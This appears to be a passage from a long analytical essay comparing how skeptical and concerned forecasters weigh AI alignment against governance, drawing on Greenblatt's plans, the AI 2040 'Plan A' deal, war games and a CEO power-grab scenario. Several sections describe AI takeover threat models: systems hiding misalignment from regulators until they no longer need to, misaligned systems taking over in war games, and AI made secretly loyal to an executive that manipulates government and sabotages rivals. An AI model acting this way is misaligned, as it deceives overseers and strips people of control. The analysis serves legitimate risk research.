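Some skeptics expect institutions to make up for technical failures. James compared humanity to an immune system and said that news of an AI doing something bad would not be enough to raise their forecast, because people would react. Kim expected governments to care more as AI became more powerful. James also described a "warning paradox", in which researchers' fear makes the world safer, so the researchers' high forecasts are one reason James's forecast is low.

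The concerned participants responded with historical examples. Riley argued that governments had handled nuclear weapons and climate change badly, and that regulation usually arrives years after the first problems. A company could also gain enormous wealth from a risky system while everyone shared the danger, so it might accept a small chance of catastrophe even if its managers fully understood the risk.

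Evidence about society's response changed the typical skeptic's estimate very little, which suggests that the typical skeptic doesn't rely mainly on that response. Skeptics' median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe was 0.10% if AI was regulated by 2030 and 0.14% if it wasn't. This is a weak test, because governments that did nothing by 2030 would still have 70 years to act. Skeptics also estimated the risk if, by 2030, there was a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had thought about it carefully expected to work. Seven of ten said this would lower their estimate, but the median was 0.10% with or without it. Skeptics may have distrusted the solution, since a panel chosen by the concerned group would decide whether it counted.

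Both results fit the superforecasters' answers about warning signs, where their risk estimates barely rose even if alignment and political attention both failed. This suggests that the median skeptic expects low risk under every combination of alignment and governance outcomes, rather than trusting governance to make up for failed alignment.

Blake, one of the skeptics, said in a recorded call with Wesley that current safeguards did not look sufficient and that people might not invent better ones in time. Blake guessed that the eventual safeguards would be "haphazard and partially effective". Wesley could not see how anyone who believed this could put the risk at one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving room for countless possibilities that nobody had thought of. Wesley replied, "Why does the complexity save you?", and said that most of those possibilities might also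 be bad for humans.

Kim and Gus seem to reason differently. They would raise their estimates from 0.02% and 0.5%, respectively, to 5% if an evaluation group found that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. So they see substantial danger if such systems existed, and their low estimates depend more on expecting developers to avoid building them or keep them under control.

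### Alignment as ordinary engineering

Several skeptics expected developers to improve alignment through testing and repair, much as they improve other software. James thought AI experts underrated "very good but not perfect guardrails". Another skeptic argued that systems trained on human data, and built on earlier systems trained the same way, would develop roughly human values.

This is only a reason to expect alignment to succeed, but some skeptics also thought that the failures would be limited. Eve shared an essay by Andrei Plakhov, a technical lead at the Russian technology company Yandex, about the thought experiment in which an AI destroys humanity to make as many paper clips as possible. Plakhov argued that a real engineer would ask for a lot of paper clips within a certain time and budget. He thought an AI with a badly specified goal of this kind might steal, evade taxes or ignore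 safety rules until workers died, but would have no reason to conquer the world.

Wesley replied that limits of this sort don't remove the incentive to seek power, and cited a mathematical paper whose results cover systems with bounded goals. Wesley also thought the reasoning that leads a weak system to steal could lead an extremely powerful one to take control from humans. Stella, another concerned participant, argued that somebody would eventually build a system with an unlimited goal, and that systems made safe by restricting their abilities couldn't stop it.

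The two camps may therefore imagine different kinds of alignment failure. Eve pictures something like a badly run factory, while Wesley pictures a new species that is more capable than people and wants a different world. A four-cell survey would have to specify how serious the failure is. Otherwise, a skeptic might give a low answer for the "neither" cell just because they imagined a smaller failure.

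### Bad outcomes over a thousand years

The camps' forecasts were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period. These included extinction caused by AI, a fall in the human population to less than half its 2023 level, and very low well-being, defined as life satisfaction below 4 out of 10 in the median country (it was about 5.7 in 2020–2022).

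| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Skeptics' median | Concerned median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The skeptics' three periods add up to about 40% although their total is 30%, because these are medians of separate answers.

Most of the narrowing comes from the wider definition. Before 2100, the concerned group's estimate for this set of outcomes is less than five times the skeptics'. The longer period accounts for the rest. Although their totals are similar, the groups disagree about when the danger comes. The concerned group thinks nearly all of it comes this century and that humanity will be fairly safe afterward if it survives, while the skeptics think the danger continues for centuries. If the risk were constant, a total of 30% would mean about 3.5% per century.

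The skeptics also worry about different outcomes. Their median estimates for the three kinds of extinction by 2100 total less than 0.1%. Their highest estimate, 4%, was for very low well-being caused mainly by people who deliberately use AI to do great harm, for example by creating a global surveillance state. The concerned group put the chance of this at 2%, and their highest estimate, 12%, was for AI intentionally causing extinction.

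A perfectly aligned system could serve a surveillance state very well. So a skeptic might rate the risk of existential catastrophe as low in all four cells, but rate the risk of wider harms, such as state surveillance, as much higher for "alignment only" than for "both adequate."

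## How far do concerned forecasters expect better governance to reduce risk?

Many concerned forecasters expect governance to matter a great deal, though the prospect of AI regulation by 2030 barely changed the typical skeptic's forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, half of the concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because of policymakers' response to AI, which at that point amounted to a few months of political attention.

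Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, has estimated how the risk of an AI takeover would change with much stronger governance. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five plans that need different amounts of political will. It puts the risk at 75% under the plan that needs the least and 7% under the plan that needs the most. The table below also gives the probability of each plan, taken from a comment by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, another AI safety researcher. The comment doesn't make clear whether these probabilities are Greenblatt's or Segerie's own.

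| Plan | What happens | Lead time for safety work | Takeover risk | Probability of plan | Probability × risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | Not given | 75% | 15% | 11.25% |
| D | A small team inside an AI company works on safety with limited computing power | Not given | 45% | 45% | 20.25% |
| C | The leading company spends its lead over rivals on safety | 2–9 months | 20% | 25% | 5.00% |
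| B | The US government secures a longer lead | 1–3 years | 13% | 10% | 1.30% |
| A | Strong international cooperation slows AI down | 10 years | 7% | 5% | 0.35% |
| **Overall** | | | | **100%** | **38.15%** |

The overall risk of 38% is nearly twice the concerned group's final median of 20% in the 2023 study, but that study would not have counted a takeover that left people alive and comfortable. Greenblatt's risks leave out the danger that a person or small group uses an obedient AI system to seize power.

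Plans D and E account for 31.5 of the 38 points. Greenblatt concludes that people should mainly try to advance Plans C and D, and that the staff and leaders of AI companies are critical. By these numbers, moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan C lowers the overall risk by 2.5 points. Moving them to Plan A instead lowers it by 3.8 points, only 1.3 points more, even though Plan A requires rival governments to cooperate.

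### Most of the drop comes before any treaty

| Step | Percentage points removed | Fall in log-odds | Risk divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| E to D | 30 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| D to C | 25 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| C to B | 7 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B to A | 6 | 0.7 | 1.9 |

Greenblatt attributes 55 points of the 68-point drop in risk to the first two steps, neither of which needs a new law. In the first, a company lets a few people work on safety. In the second, its leaders are also willing to use a few months of their lead for that work. A forecaster who thought that only a treaty could prevent a takeover would attribute almost the whole drop to the last step. If these estimates contain a threshold, it is low, and Plans A and B are well above it.

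The steps between plans are more even in log-odds. Under the logistic threshold model, they would be equal if each plan added the same amount of effort. But political will has no natural unit, so a large step may only mean that two plans differ greatly in political will.

Lead time is a better scale for the last three plans. The geometric midpoints of their ranges are about 4 months for Plan C, 21 for Plan B and 120 for Plan A. Each doubling of lead time divides the odds of takeover by about 1.25 between C and B, and by about 1.3 between B and A. The proportional effect of a doubling is therefore roughly constant, but each extra year reduces the risk by less. The 17 months between C and B remove 7 percentage points, and the next eight years remove only 6.

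Segerie doubts that Plan B belongs where Greenblatt puts it. It assumes that the United States can spend one to three years on safety work while China, a close competitor, keeps going. Greenblatt's brief reply mentioned sabotaging Chinese AI companies. Segerie then asked the chatbot Claude to redo the estimate, and it answered about 27% instead of 13%. That number tells us nothing about what forecasters believe, but the objection could change the shape of the curve. If Plan B's risk really were 27% and Plan C's stayed at 20%, more political will would make the world *less* safe until other countries joined in. (The chatbot raised the risk for Plans C and D too, since they face the same competition.)

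### The same totals from opposite beliefs

Each of Greenblatt's five risks is an average over worlds where alignment is easy and worlds where it is hard. In the four-cell table, he gives the overall risk for each level of governance but not the risk in each cell. Two forecasters could therefore agree with his estimates for Plans A and D for opposite reasons.

| | First forecaster, Plan D | First forecaster, Plan A | Second forecaster, Plan D | Second forecaster, Plan A |
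|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that alignment is adequate | 50% | 97.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Risk if alignment is adequate | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Risk if alignment is inadequate | 85% | 85% | 85% | 9% |
| **Overall risk** | **45%** | **7%** | **45%** | **7%** |

The first forecaster thinks governance only gives researchers time to solve alignment, and that if they fail, the risk is 85% with or without a treaty. The second thinks a treaty doesn't help researchers, but that governments could hold back almost any unaligned system.

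If Plan A counts as adequate governance and Plan D as inadequate, the interaction contrast is zero for the first forecaster and +76 points for the second. Greenblatt's numbers are therefore compatible with believing that governance can't replace alignment at all, and also with believing strongly that it can.

He describes the plans mostly by how much time they give for safety work, which sounds more like the first forecaster. But Plan A also includes a slow, controlled rise in AI abilities, which might lower the risk even if the safety work went badly.

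### A deal to delay superintelligence until 2040

*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, describes in much more detail what strong governance might look like. The project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. In the new one, a recommendation rather than a prediction, the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) from 2030 to 2040. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Greenblatt is another, so the project's estimates are not independent of Greenblatt's.

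Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the writer Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, explains the deal:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down existing ones. The authors expect to find 98.5% of them.
2. The chips go into data centers that both countries can inspect. The governments set a limit on how capable AI may become and raise it together.
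3. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts. Researchers don't yet trust these systems, so they keep them in guarded data centers and have other AI systems watch them.
4. Billions of these systems work on alignment. Superintelligence follows only when people are confident that the problem is solved.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors don't expect Plan A to happen. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview with Kokotajlo from late July 2026, puts their estimates for Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Dave Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports 3–15%. A column by the company Timewell gives the same 3–15% range and adds that they consider an all-out race the most likely path, at 25–50%. Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo changed his estimate soon after the scenario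 came out. This may explain why the ranges differ.

Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if Plan A happens. He thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI under present race conditions. If losing control usually means catastrophe, Plan A would reduce the risk by at least 35 percentage points, close to the 38-point difference between Greenblatt's risk estimates for Plans D and A.

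The deal itself may not account for all of that reduction. Rival governments that could agree to such a plan and carry it out would probably be unusually competent or frightened, and either trait would make the world safer in other ways. Alexander acknowledges that the scenario gives America the foresight to make only good choices. Kokotajlo's 15% also doesn't cover attempts at Plan A that never become a deal, and the critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that an attempt would fail by the plan's own standards.

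### What the remaining 15% consists of

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo says the most likely way for Plan A to fail is that regulators approve a dangerous AI system because they wrongly think it is safe. He worries most about the early years, before regulators have much experience. His second worry is that the deal breaks down, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan that has nothing to do with AI.

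Both are failures of governance, so 15% is probably too high for the risk when governance is adequate throughout. But the regulators' mistake would be catastrophic only because the system was misaligned, and they might make it because nobody could tell. A system that understands its situation may hide its misalignment until it no longer needs to. Governments can't stop a system they don't recognize as dangerous, so they need some of the science of alignment to govern well.

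The second worry makes Kokotajlo's risk estimates puzzling. According to Friedman, the project estimates a 48% chance that the deal collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. If Kokotajlo's total risk under Plan A is 15%, the risk after such a breakdown can be at most about 31%, even if all the risk comes from breakdowns. That is well below the risk of more than 50% that he seems to see in today's race.

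One explanation is that Kokotajlo expects a failed deal to leave the world much better prepared than it is now. He says that science would have advanced and more people would understand the danger, but he calls the situation only "maybe somewhat better" than if there had been no deal. Another explanation is that many of the breakdowns in the 48% are mild. The project's estimate and Kokotajlo's may also be inconsistent with each other.

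A broken deal could also make things worse. Computing power would have kept growing while the deal lasted, so a new race might start with ten or even a hundred times as many chips. The proposed solution is to ensure that each country can destroy the other's new data centers, for instance by having China build in Canada and the United States in Mongolia. Friedman objects that valuable and deliberately vulnerable targets can tempt a country to strike first.

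### Why time matters so much to Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in the few months a race would allow. Developers may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes redo a training run with a different design. He also thinks some methods may be impractical for a company in a race, such as a technique that works but needs ten times as much computing power. Under Plan A, developers could wait a year or two until they had that much.

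He doubts that even ten years would be enough if only humans did the research. He finds it plausible that a few years would be enough with a billion trustworthy AI researchers that were as capable as human ones and thought a hundred times faster.

So he argues for governance mostly as a way to get alignment done, like the first hypothetical forecaster above. He thinks it may be impossible to build an aligned superintelligence at maximum speed, in which case the "alignment only" cell would have very little probability. He could still estimate the risk in that cell for a survey, but his answer would have little effect on his overall forecast.

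Plan A does let governance substitute for alignment in one case. If researchers haven't solved alignment by 2040, the pause can continue indefinitely, and while it lasts, the plan relies entirely on governance to prevent catastrophe.

The AI Futures Project's war games suggest how the authors and their guests think about the four combinations. In about a hundred exercises, people played governments, companies and AI systems over roughly a year of crisis. Most games began with a race. These usually ended with superintelligent systems that could easily take over if misaligned, and the systems often did take over. When the person playing the AI systems decided that they were aligned, humanity avoided a takeover and the players fought over who would hold power. In one game, AI systems at several companies warned that they couldn't safely align their successors, and the human executives told them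 to go faster.

About ten games began with an informal agreement between the United States and China on something like Plan A. They went much better on average, but in roughly two of them nobody made good use of the extra time the agreement provided. In one, governments restricted computing power so tightly, and knew so little about how companies were using it, that alignment research made little progress. After a couple of years a new administration relaxed the restrictions, development sped up, and misaligned systems took over.

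In the games, governance without alignment delayed catastrophe but didn't prevent it. This isn't evidence that the same would happen in reality, because a player decides whether the AI systems are aligned and what it would take to align them. The games are better evidence of what concerned people assume, which seems to be that alignment is necessary in the end and that governance makes achieving it more likely.

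### The case for a halt

MIRI, Yudkowsky's research institute, sees no prospect of aligning a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and wants countries to stop trying to build one. *AI 2040* includes this option as Plan S, short for "shut it all down".

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes MIRI's president, Nate Soares, who calls the scenario the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen but doubts that the plan would work as written. Soares expects people who rely on AI systems for alignment research to settle on wrong answers. He says the honest conclusion would probably be to back off, but people are unlikely to listen. His hope for Plan A is that it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a halt.

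If alignment is not on track, governance has to be enough by itself. This reasoning fits the either-suffices rule, but someone who believes that the world eventually needs both alignment and governance could want a halt just as much. While adequate alignment is out of reach, the only choice is between "neither" and "governance only". Preferring "governance only" shows that a person thinks a halt would help, but not whether they think aligned AI would be safe without good governance.

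Soares and Greenblatt differ mainly on partial governance. Mowshowitz also quotes Greenblatt as saying that Plan A is fairly robust to partial or low-quality implementation, and that verification and very strong transparency would help a lot by themselves. This fits the smooth decline in Greenblatt's estimates. Soares thinks that even a full Plan A would probably fail unless it turned into something stricter.

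A commenter in the AI Futures Project's discussion on LessWrong takes a more extreme view, giving a 98% probability of extinction or the loss of any real human control if the major AI companies keep making regular progress in anything like their present way. The commenter thinks complicated regulation would hardly change that if it let the research continue. On this view, the threshold at which governance substantially reduces risk is close to a complete ban. On Greenblatt's five-level scale, such a forecaster might answer 98% for Plan E and not much less for Plan A.

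The disagreement affects what counts as "adequate governance" in a four-cell survey. Greenblatt could picture Plan A and answer 7%, while the commenter could consider the same treaty inadequate and put it in the "neither" cell.

### How long would a treaty last?

Kokotajlo objects to a halt mainly because it probably wouldn't hold, and AI development would then resume at full speed. Alexander points to arms control. The START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades before the last one was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

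Alexander also gives technical reasons why a delay should last decades at most. A government that hid 1.5% of its country's AI chips might secretly reach superintelligence in a bit more than a decade. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so work that now takes a data center the size of a city may one day need only a university's equipment, and inspectors could never find every machine that powerful. Meanwhile, other dangers that aligned AI might help prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, would continue. He concludes that people should spend the delay solving alignment.

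If the project's 48% estimate were the chance of a deal failing in any ten-year period, the deal would have about a 20% chance of lasting 25 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting until 2100. The yearly risk of failure would have to be about one seventh as high for the deal to have an even chance of reaching 2100. These figures are pessimistic, because the 48% includes serious impairment as well as collapse, and because countries can renew or repair a treaty. The blog Bayesian Investor mentions the hope that a deal could become more stable over time as powerful AI systems help countries enforce their promises, though countries would lose some of that help under a halt.

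Friedman thinks inspections can't solve the problem, because they can show that a country has broken the agreement but can't give it a reason to stay in once the balance of power has changed. The concessions that would attract China, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are also the ones Washington is least likely to make.

Kokotajlo treats all this as an open question, and would consider switching to something like a halt if he became convinced that it was more feasible and more stable than Plan A. So his disagreement with MIRI is partly about politics. Two people could agree on all four cell estimates and still recommend different plans because they disagree about how long a treaty would last.

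### Does delay protect anyone by itself?

Another commenter on LessWrong proposes a halt whose effects would last even if the treaty failed. Governments would destroy a large share of existing AI chips, the factories that make them and the most advanced machines inside those factories, and would break up the teams that know how to build them. If the treaty collapsed, rebuilding the industry and training cutting-edge AI would take another 10 to 20 years, which countries could use to negotiate again.

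The commenter trusts governments to control physical objects but not research. They imagine an Indian company that publishes a vague paper on a new kind of training data, after which its AI seems subtly smarter. The American regulator has 200 employees, 50 of whom joined because they care about an ocean data center that is harming fish. By the time the regulator has talked to its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and America have copied the method. Months later, signs emerge that the method makes AI systems more likely to scheme, but the president is busy. The commenter doubts that this sort of regulation could slow progress by more than a factor of two.

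In one reply, someone on the AI Futures side concedes that dismantling the industry might be as good as Plan A or better, but worries that a country could run a secret project. A hundred thousand hidden chips might give that country a decisive advantage in a world without advanced chips, but they would give it little advantage under Plan A, where everyone else would have far more.

A second reply is that delay is worth much less if nobody uses advanced AI for research in the meantime. This assumes that time helps mainly because AI systems can work during it. The commenter who wants to dismantle the industry thinks time helps anyway, because if the great powers of 2126 got along as well as France and Germany do now, they could restart AI development far more safely. That improvement would come from better governance, without any progress on alignment. Another participant hopes that the extra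 time would let people raise human intelligence, and suggests that we may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. Kokotajlo's side answers that a large increase in intelligence across the whole population would take at least about 40 years, even if everything moved quickly.

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok doubts the value of delay for the opposite reason. In a response that Mowshowitz quotes, Tabarrok asks what anyone could have learned in a 2023 pause that would have made Claude Mythos, a powerful 2026 model from Anthropic, safe. He argues that safety has improved together with capabilities, and that companies have good commercial reasons to make their products controllable. Larsen replied that Plan A pauses only after AI reaches the level of top human experts, so that researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones.

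Mowshowitz agrees with a critic that Plan A makes sense only if alignment is hard enough to need the extra time but easy enough to solve before the deal collapses. In a simple model where alignment takes an unknown number of years, a temporary delay prevents catastrophe only if alignment takes longer than a race would allow but less time than the deal provides. Kokotajlo's estimates imply at least a 35% chance that the time needed falls in this range, and Greenblatt's imply about 38%.

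Tabarrok would presumably give a much lower figure, because he expects companies to solve the problem on their normal schedule. Soares would too, because he expects the problem to outlast the deal. If a survey asked both of them how far Plan A would reduce the risk, they might give the same small number, even though Tabarrok puts the risk without the plan near zero and Soares puts it near 100%.

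## Would solved alignment be enough in the eyes of concerned forecasters?

In September 2022 Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 50%. He split the other 50% among the ways humanity might avoid one. He posted the estimate in *Forecasting thread* (elifland, 2022), an online discussion he had started about how the risk depends on when advanced AI arrives.

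| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | 50% |
| Alignment turns out not to be very hard, and common-sense precautions are enough | 10% |
| Researchers solve alignment mostly by hard technical work, with little help from governance but probably a lot from weaker AI systems | 20% |
| Researchers solve alignment by hard technical work, and governance helps very strongly by slowing development | 20% |

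Alignment works in all three good outcomes, so governance alone produces none of them. This fits the asymmetric rule, under which alignment is necessary and governance only helps.

Lifland may have had another reason to leave out the case of governance alone, though. In the same post, he gave probabilities for when AGI would arrive, ending with a 38% chance that it comes after 2060. They add up to 100%, so he assigned no probability to a world that never builds AGI. He apparently thought a permanent halt had almost no chance, and his numbers don't show how safe he would consider the world if one occurred.

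They also don't show whether alignment is enough. Some of the 50% for catastrophe could come from worlds where researchers solve alignment but somebody uses obedient AI systems to do terrible harm. Suppose 5 of those 50 points came from such worlds, all of them badly governed. If the first two good outcomes also count as badly governed, the risk with alignment only would be 5 out of 35, or about 14%. If none of the 50 points came from such worlds, that risk would be zero.

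### Three levels of difficulty

We can also read the split as a set of thresholds. In some worlds, alignment is so easy that ordinary precautions are enough. In others, it takes hard technical work, and in still others, that work succeeds only if governments provide a lot of extra time. The next table shows the risk on this reading if Lifland expected the technical work and government help to happen whenever they were needed.

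| What people do | Worlds saved | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary precautions | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary precautions and strong governance | 10% | 90% |
| Hard technical work | 30% | 70% |
| Hard technical work and strong governance | 50% | 50% |

The interaction contrast is −20 points, because governance removes 20 points of risk if researchers do the hard work and none if they don't. (The second row is a guess. Extra time might help even fairly careless developers.)

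Strong governance could reduce the risk by much more than 20 percentage points. Lifland's last 20% covers only the worlds that need strong governance and get it. If governments cooperate that well 40% of the time, regardless of how hard alignment is, then half of all worlds must need strong governance, since 40% of 50% is 20%. Guaranteed cooperation would then lower the risk from 70% to 20%.

The same reasoning gives a minimum for how likely Lifland thought strong cooperation was. The first two good outcomes account for 30% of worlds, so at most 70% can need cooperation. He gave the last good outcome 20%, so the chance of cooperation must be at least 20 out of 70, or 29%. That looks optimistic next to the 5–20% that he and his co-authors now give for *AI 2040: Plan A* or something like it, since even 20% would limit the last good outcome to 14%. But weaker forms of cooperation than Plan A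 may have counted in 2022.

The table treats alignment as work that people do. A survey could instead ask Lifland to assume that researchers *have solved* alignment, and governance would then seem much less important. In the split, governance helps only by giving researchers the time they need to solve alignment, and any such help would already have happened. The same beliefs can therefore make governance look like a strong complement to alignment research and almost irrelevant once the research has succeeded.

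Lifland also estimated that the risk would fall from 65% if AGI arrived before 2025 to 45% if it arrived after 2060. More than three extra decades therefore lowered his estimate by only about 20 percentage points, but nobody had arranged this delay or made plans to use it. He expected the extra time to help mainly by giving technical researchers longer to work. He was unsure whether it would make cooperation easier. There would probably be more warning signs, but the companies leading a later race might not care about alignment at all.

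### Lifland's later views

Lifland does not seem to have published a newer split. Lists of public estimates now give his estimate of the overall risk as about 35–40%, without dividing up the good outcomes. In episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI safety research, he says he is "just generally confused about the chance that alignment would go well".

The interview does suggest he became less hopeful about governments. In the better ending of *AI 2027*, the leading company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer way of building AI, which happens to work. Lifland says he and his co-authors tried for a while to write an ending that would also go well if alignment took longer. They had trouble making any version realistic because the geopolitical assumptions were too hard to believe.

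The host, Daniel Filan, suggested that this ending is a forecast of what governments would do, with some "wishcasting" about alignment, and that the team's next scenario (*AI 2040*, then unpublished) would be the reverse. Lifland agreed. In terms of the 2022 split, technical work succeeds without much help in the better ending of *AI 2027*, while governments provide the time in *AI 2040*.

Lifland has also tried out a very simple model of alignment, in which the chance of success depends on how much computing power a company devotes to alignment, relative to what it would use to go full speed, and on how well its leaders and alignment team make decisions. Governance could improve both. But Lifland thinks such a model is of little use until someone can estimate how likely a given training process is to produce the intended goals. Judging how much governance would help requires the same estimate.

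### How much did researchers expect from research?

Two older surveys came closer to asking what technical work could achieve alone. In a 2020 LessWrong thread called "AGI Predictions", Daniel Kokotajlo put the risk of existential catastrophe at 53% if everyone then working on alignment continued, and at 93% if the alignment research community did no further work.

A commenter concluded from this gap that the community had about a 43% chance of saving the world in cases where nothing else would. Kokotajlo saw only a 7% chance of avoiding catastrophe without the community, either because somebody else solved the problem or because the danger was never real. The community would remove 40 of the remaining 93 percentage points of risk, or about 43% of them.

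The commenter couldn't see why one small group should be so much more likely to succeed than everyone else. AI developers have to make AI do roughly what they want, or it would be useless to them. If the community had a 43% chance of solving the problem, ordinary developers should have a decent chance too.

Kokotajlo replied that he had made both estimates quickly. He still believed the 7%, because without the community fewer capable people would work on the problem, and they would do so half-heartedly. He conceded that he might be too optimistic about what the community could achieve. One participant in the thread had thought the question was about a world where nobody cares about safety, and lowered their estimate after noticing the mistake.

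The 40-point gap depends on both the community's chance of solving alignment and how much solving it would reduce the risk. If the community either solves the problem or makes no difference, and solving it would remove all the risk, the community needs a 43% chance of success to bring the risk down from 93% to 53%. If a 20% risk would remain after solving it, the community needs a 55% chance. Kokotajlo's answers are compatible with any remaining risk up to 53%, so he could have believed that solving alignment was enough or that it was far from enough.

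The gap also includes some governance, because persuading a company to use safety methods is different from inventing them. Kokotajlo thought that OpenAI and DeepMind were taking safety "mildly seriously" because members of the community worked there.

### Is an unused solution a technical failure?

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent a two-question survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, at organizations including OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and MIRI, and 44 replied. He asked how likely the future was to turn out drastically less valuable than it could have been as a result of each of two causes. The median answer was 20% for humanity not doing enough technical safety research and 30% for AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

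For the first question, Bensinger suggested comparing our world with one where ten thousand top researchers had spent the equivalent of 200 years on technical safety well before AGI arrived. The difference between a person's two answers therefore roughly measures how much danger from misaligned systems would remain even after that much research.

Most respondents thought some would remain, but usually not much. Of the 43 who gave single numbers, 29 gave a higher answer to the second question. For the median respondent, the first answer was five sixths of the second. (The comparison is loose because the first question also covers other dangers that technical research could prevent.)

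The respondents' comments show that they disagreed about what counts as a technical failure. One, who answered 26% and 66%, explained that builders might apply a solution badly or not at all, that competition might put anyone who invested in alignment at a disadvantage, or that alignment might be impossible. The first two possibilities are mainly failures of governance. Another respondent, who answered 68% and 63%, counted failure to apply known research under the first question. So these two people may have had similar worries but counted them under different questions.

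A respondent from OpenAI, who answered 15% and 30%, distinguished two versions of the imaginary research effort. If the ten thousand researchers only hand over a blueprint, the people who build AGI may ignore it. If the researchers build the system themselves, the respondent's first answer would rise from 15% to about 30%. On these numbers, half the value of the research depends on whether the people who build AGI use it.

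The thought experiment can also implicitly include governance along with research. A respondent who answered 25% and 30% pointed out that a civilization willing to stop everything for such a research project must already be willing to give up a lot of competitive advantage. This willingness would remove most of the danger, so the small gap between the two answers does not mean that the respondent trusted research alone.

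Neither survey separately measures the risk that remains when AI systems do exactly what their owners want. Bensinger's second question excludes that risk, and the estimates in "AGI Predictions" combine it with other risks.

### An aligned AI with an ambitious owner

Alex Kastner's scenario for the AI Futures Project, *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), describes one such danger. It assumes that developers can give AI systems the goals they intend but that nobody can reliably check what those goals are. It also assumes that one company has a clear lead and that its chief executive wants power.

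In the summer of 2027, the chief executive fears that the government will take over the company. He has access to an internal AI system that never refuses a request and keeps no logs. He persuades a few submissive employees to give him extra permissions, supposedly for an investigation into spies, and the system uses those permissions to train the company's other AI systems to be secretly loyal to him.

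The government sets up an oversight committee some months later, but by then the AI systems are loyal to the company's chief executive, and each generation passes that loyalty on to the next. The systems persuade the government to merge rival projects into the company. They spread through the economy and the armed forces, improve the chief executive's public image and quietly sabotage his rivals. In the end the country is peaceful and prosperous, but the president is a figurehead and the chief executive controls most of the future.

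Members of the AI Futures Project estimate a 2–20% chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, assuming AI systems themselves don't take over. Their estimates would be higher if they also included a small group seizing power.

They also think governance could prevent this. They expect an appropriately concerned government to find it considerably easier to stop insiders from creating secret loyalties than to prevent misalignment. It could require transparency from the companies, monitor every employee with tools that nobody can disable, and make AI systems used inside the companies follow the same published rules as those used outside them.

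The team also thinks a chief executive is less likely to take over if alignment is so hard that only a government-led slowdown can solve it. Such a slowdown would probably put officials inside the company, where they could notice a plot, so this kind of takeover is most likely if alignment is easy.

Lifland's split allows a rough estimate of this risk in the "alignment only" cell. Of the 50 percentage points he gives to success, 30 are for outcomes without strong governance. If the whole risk of dictatorship falls on those outcomes, an average of 2–20% across all successes becomes 3–33% in the ones without strong governance. The calculation combines forecasts made by different people three years apart, and it counts only dictatorship by chief executives. Kastner notes that heads of state could do something similar.

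A commenter on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* thinks secret loyalties would matter less than the scenario implies. The commenter guesses that subtle manipulation, such as changing what people see on social media, could make a chief executive at most about ten times as likely to become dictator, so odds of one in a thousand would rise to only about one in a hundred. The commenter has little confidence in this guess because it depends on how hard it is to shift political power by such means.

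The plot is also risky for the chief executive, because he can't inspect the goals of his AI systems any better than the government can. He couldn't tell a loyal system from one that was using him and would discard him later, so he would have to be unreasonably confident that alignment had worked. This might deter some people from trying.

Kokotajlo cites the danger of dictatorship as a reason for a deal with China. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarize, he says that a president can't use nuclear weapons to become dictator of the United States because they are nearly useless in domestic politics, whereas superintelligence would be extremely effective there. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues more generally that once AI systems run much of the economy, the government and the military, their goals will largely determine the future, so whoever chooses those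 goals could end up making all the important decisions.

Many other concerned people now give this danger a high priority. In a February 2026 survey, 43 of 59 leaders and researchers working on existential risk said their community should spend more on preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to create a permanent authoritarian state. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing takeover by misaligned AI. They may favor this shift because they think others have neglected the danger of people seizing power, even if they don't consider it more likely. A critic complained that the organizers had invited people with similar views and given them widely read memos promoting this priority.

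### Does a comfortable dictatorship count as a catastrophe?

Kastner's scenario ends with everyone alive and most people better off. A forecaster asked about extinction would count it as a success, as would one using the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of catastrophe, which requires a collapse of population or output. A forecaster asked about a permanent loss of human control might count it as a catastrophe, although at least one human would still be in control.

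Takeover by AI raises the same problem. Lifland puts the chance that misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50%, because keeping people alive would take very few of its resources. In the 2026 survey, one respondent put the chance of human extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't call it disempowerment if humanity's considered preferences still had a major influence.

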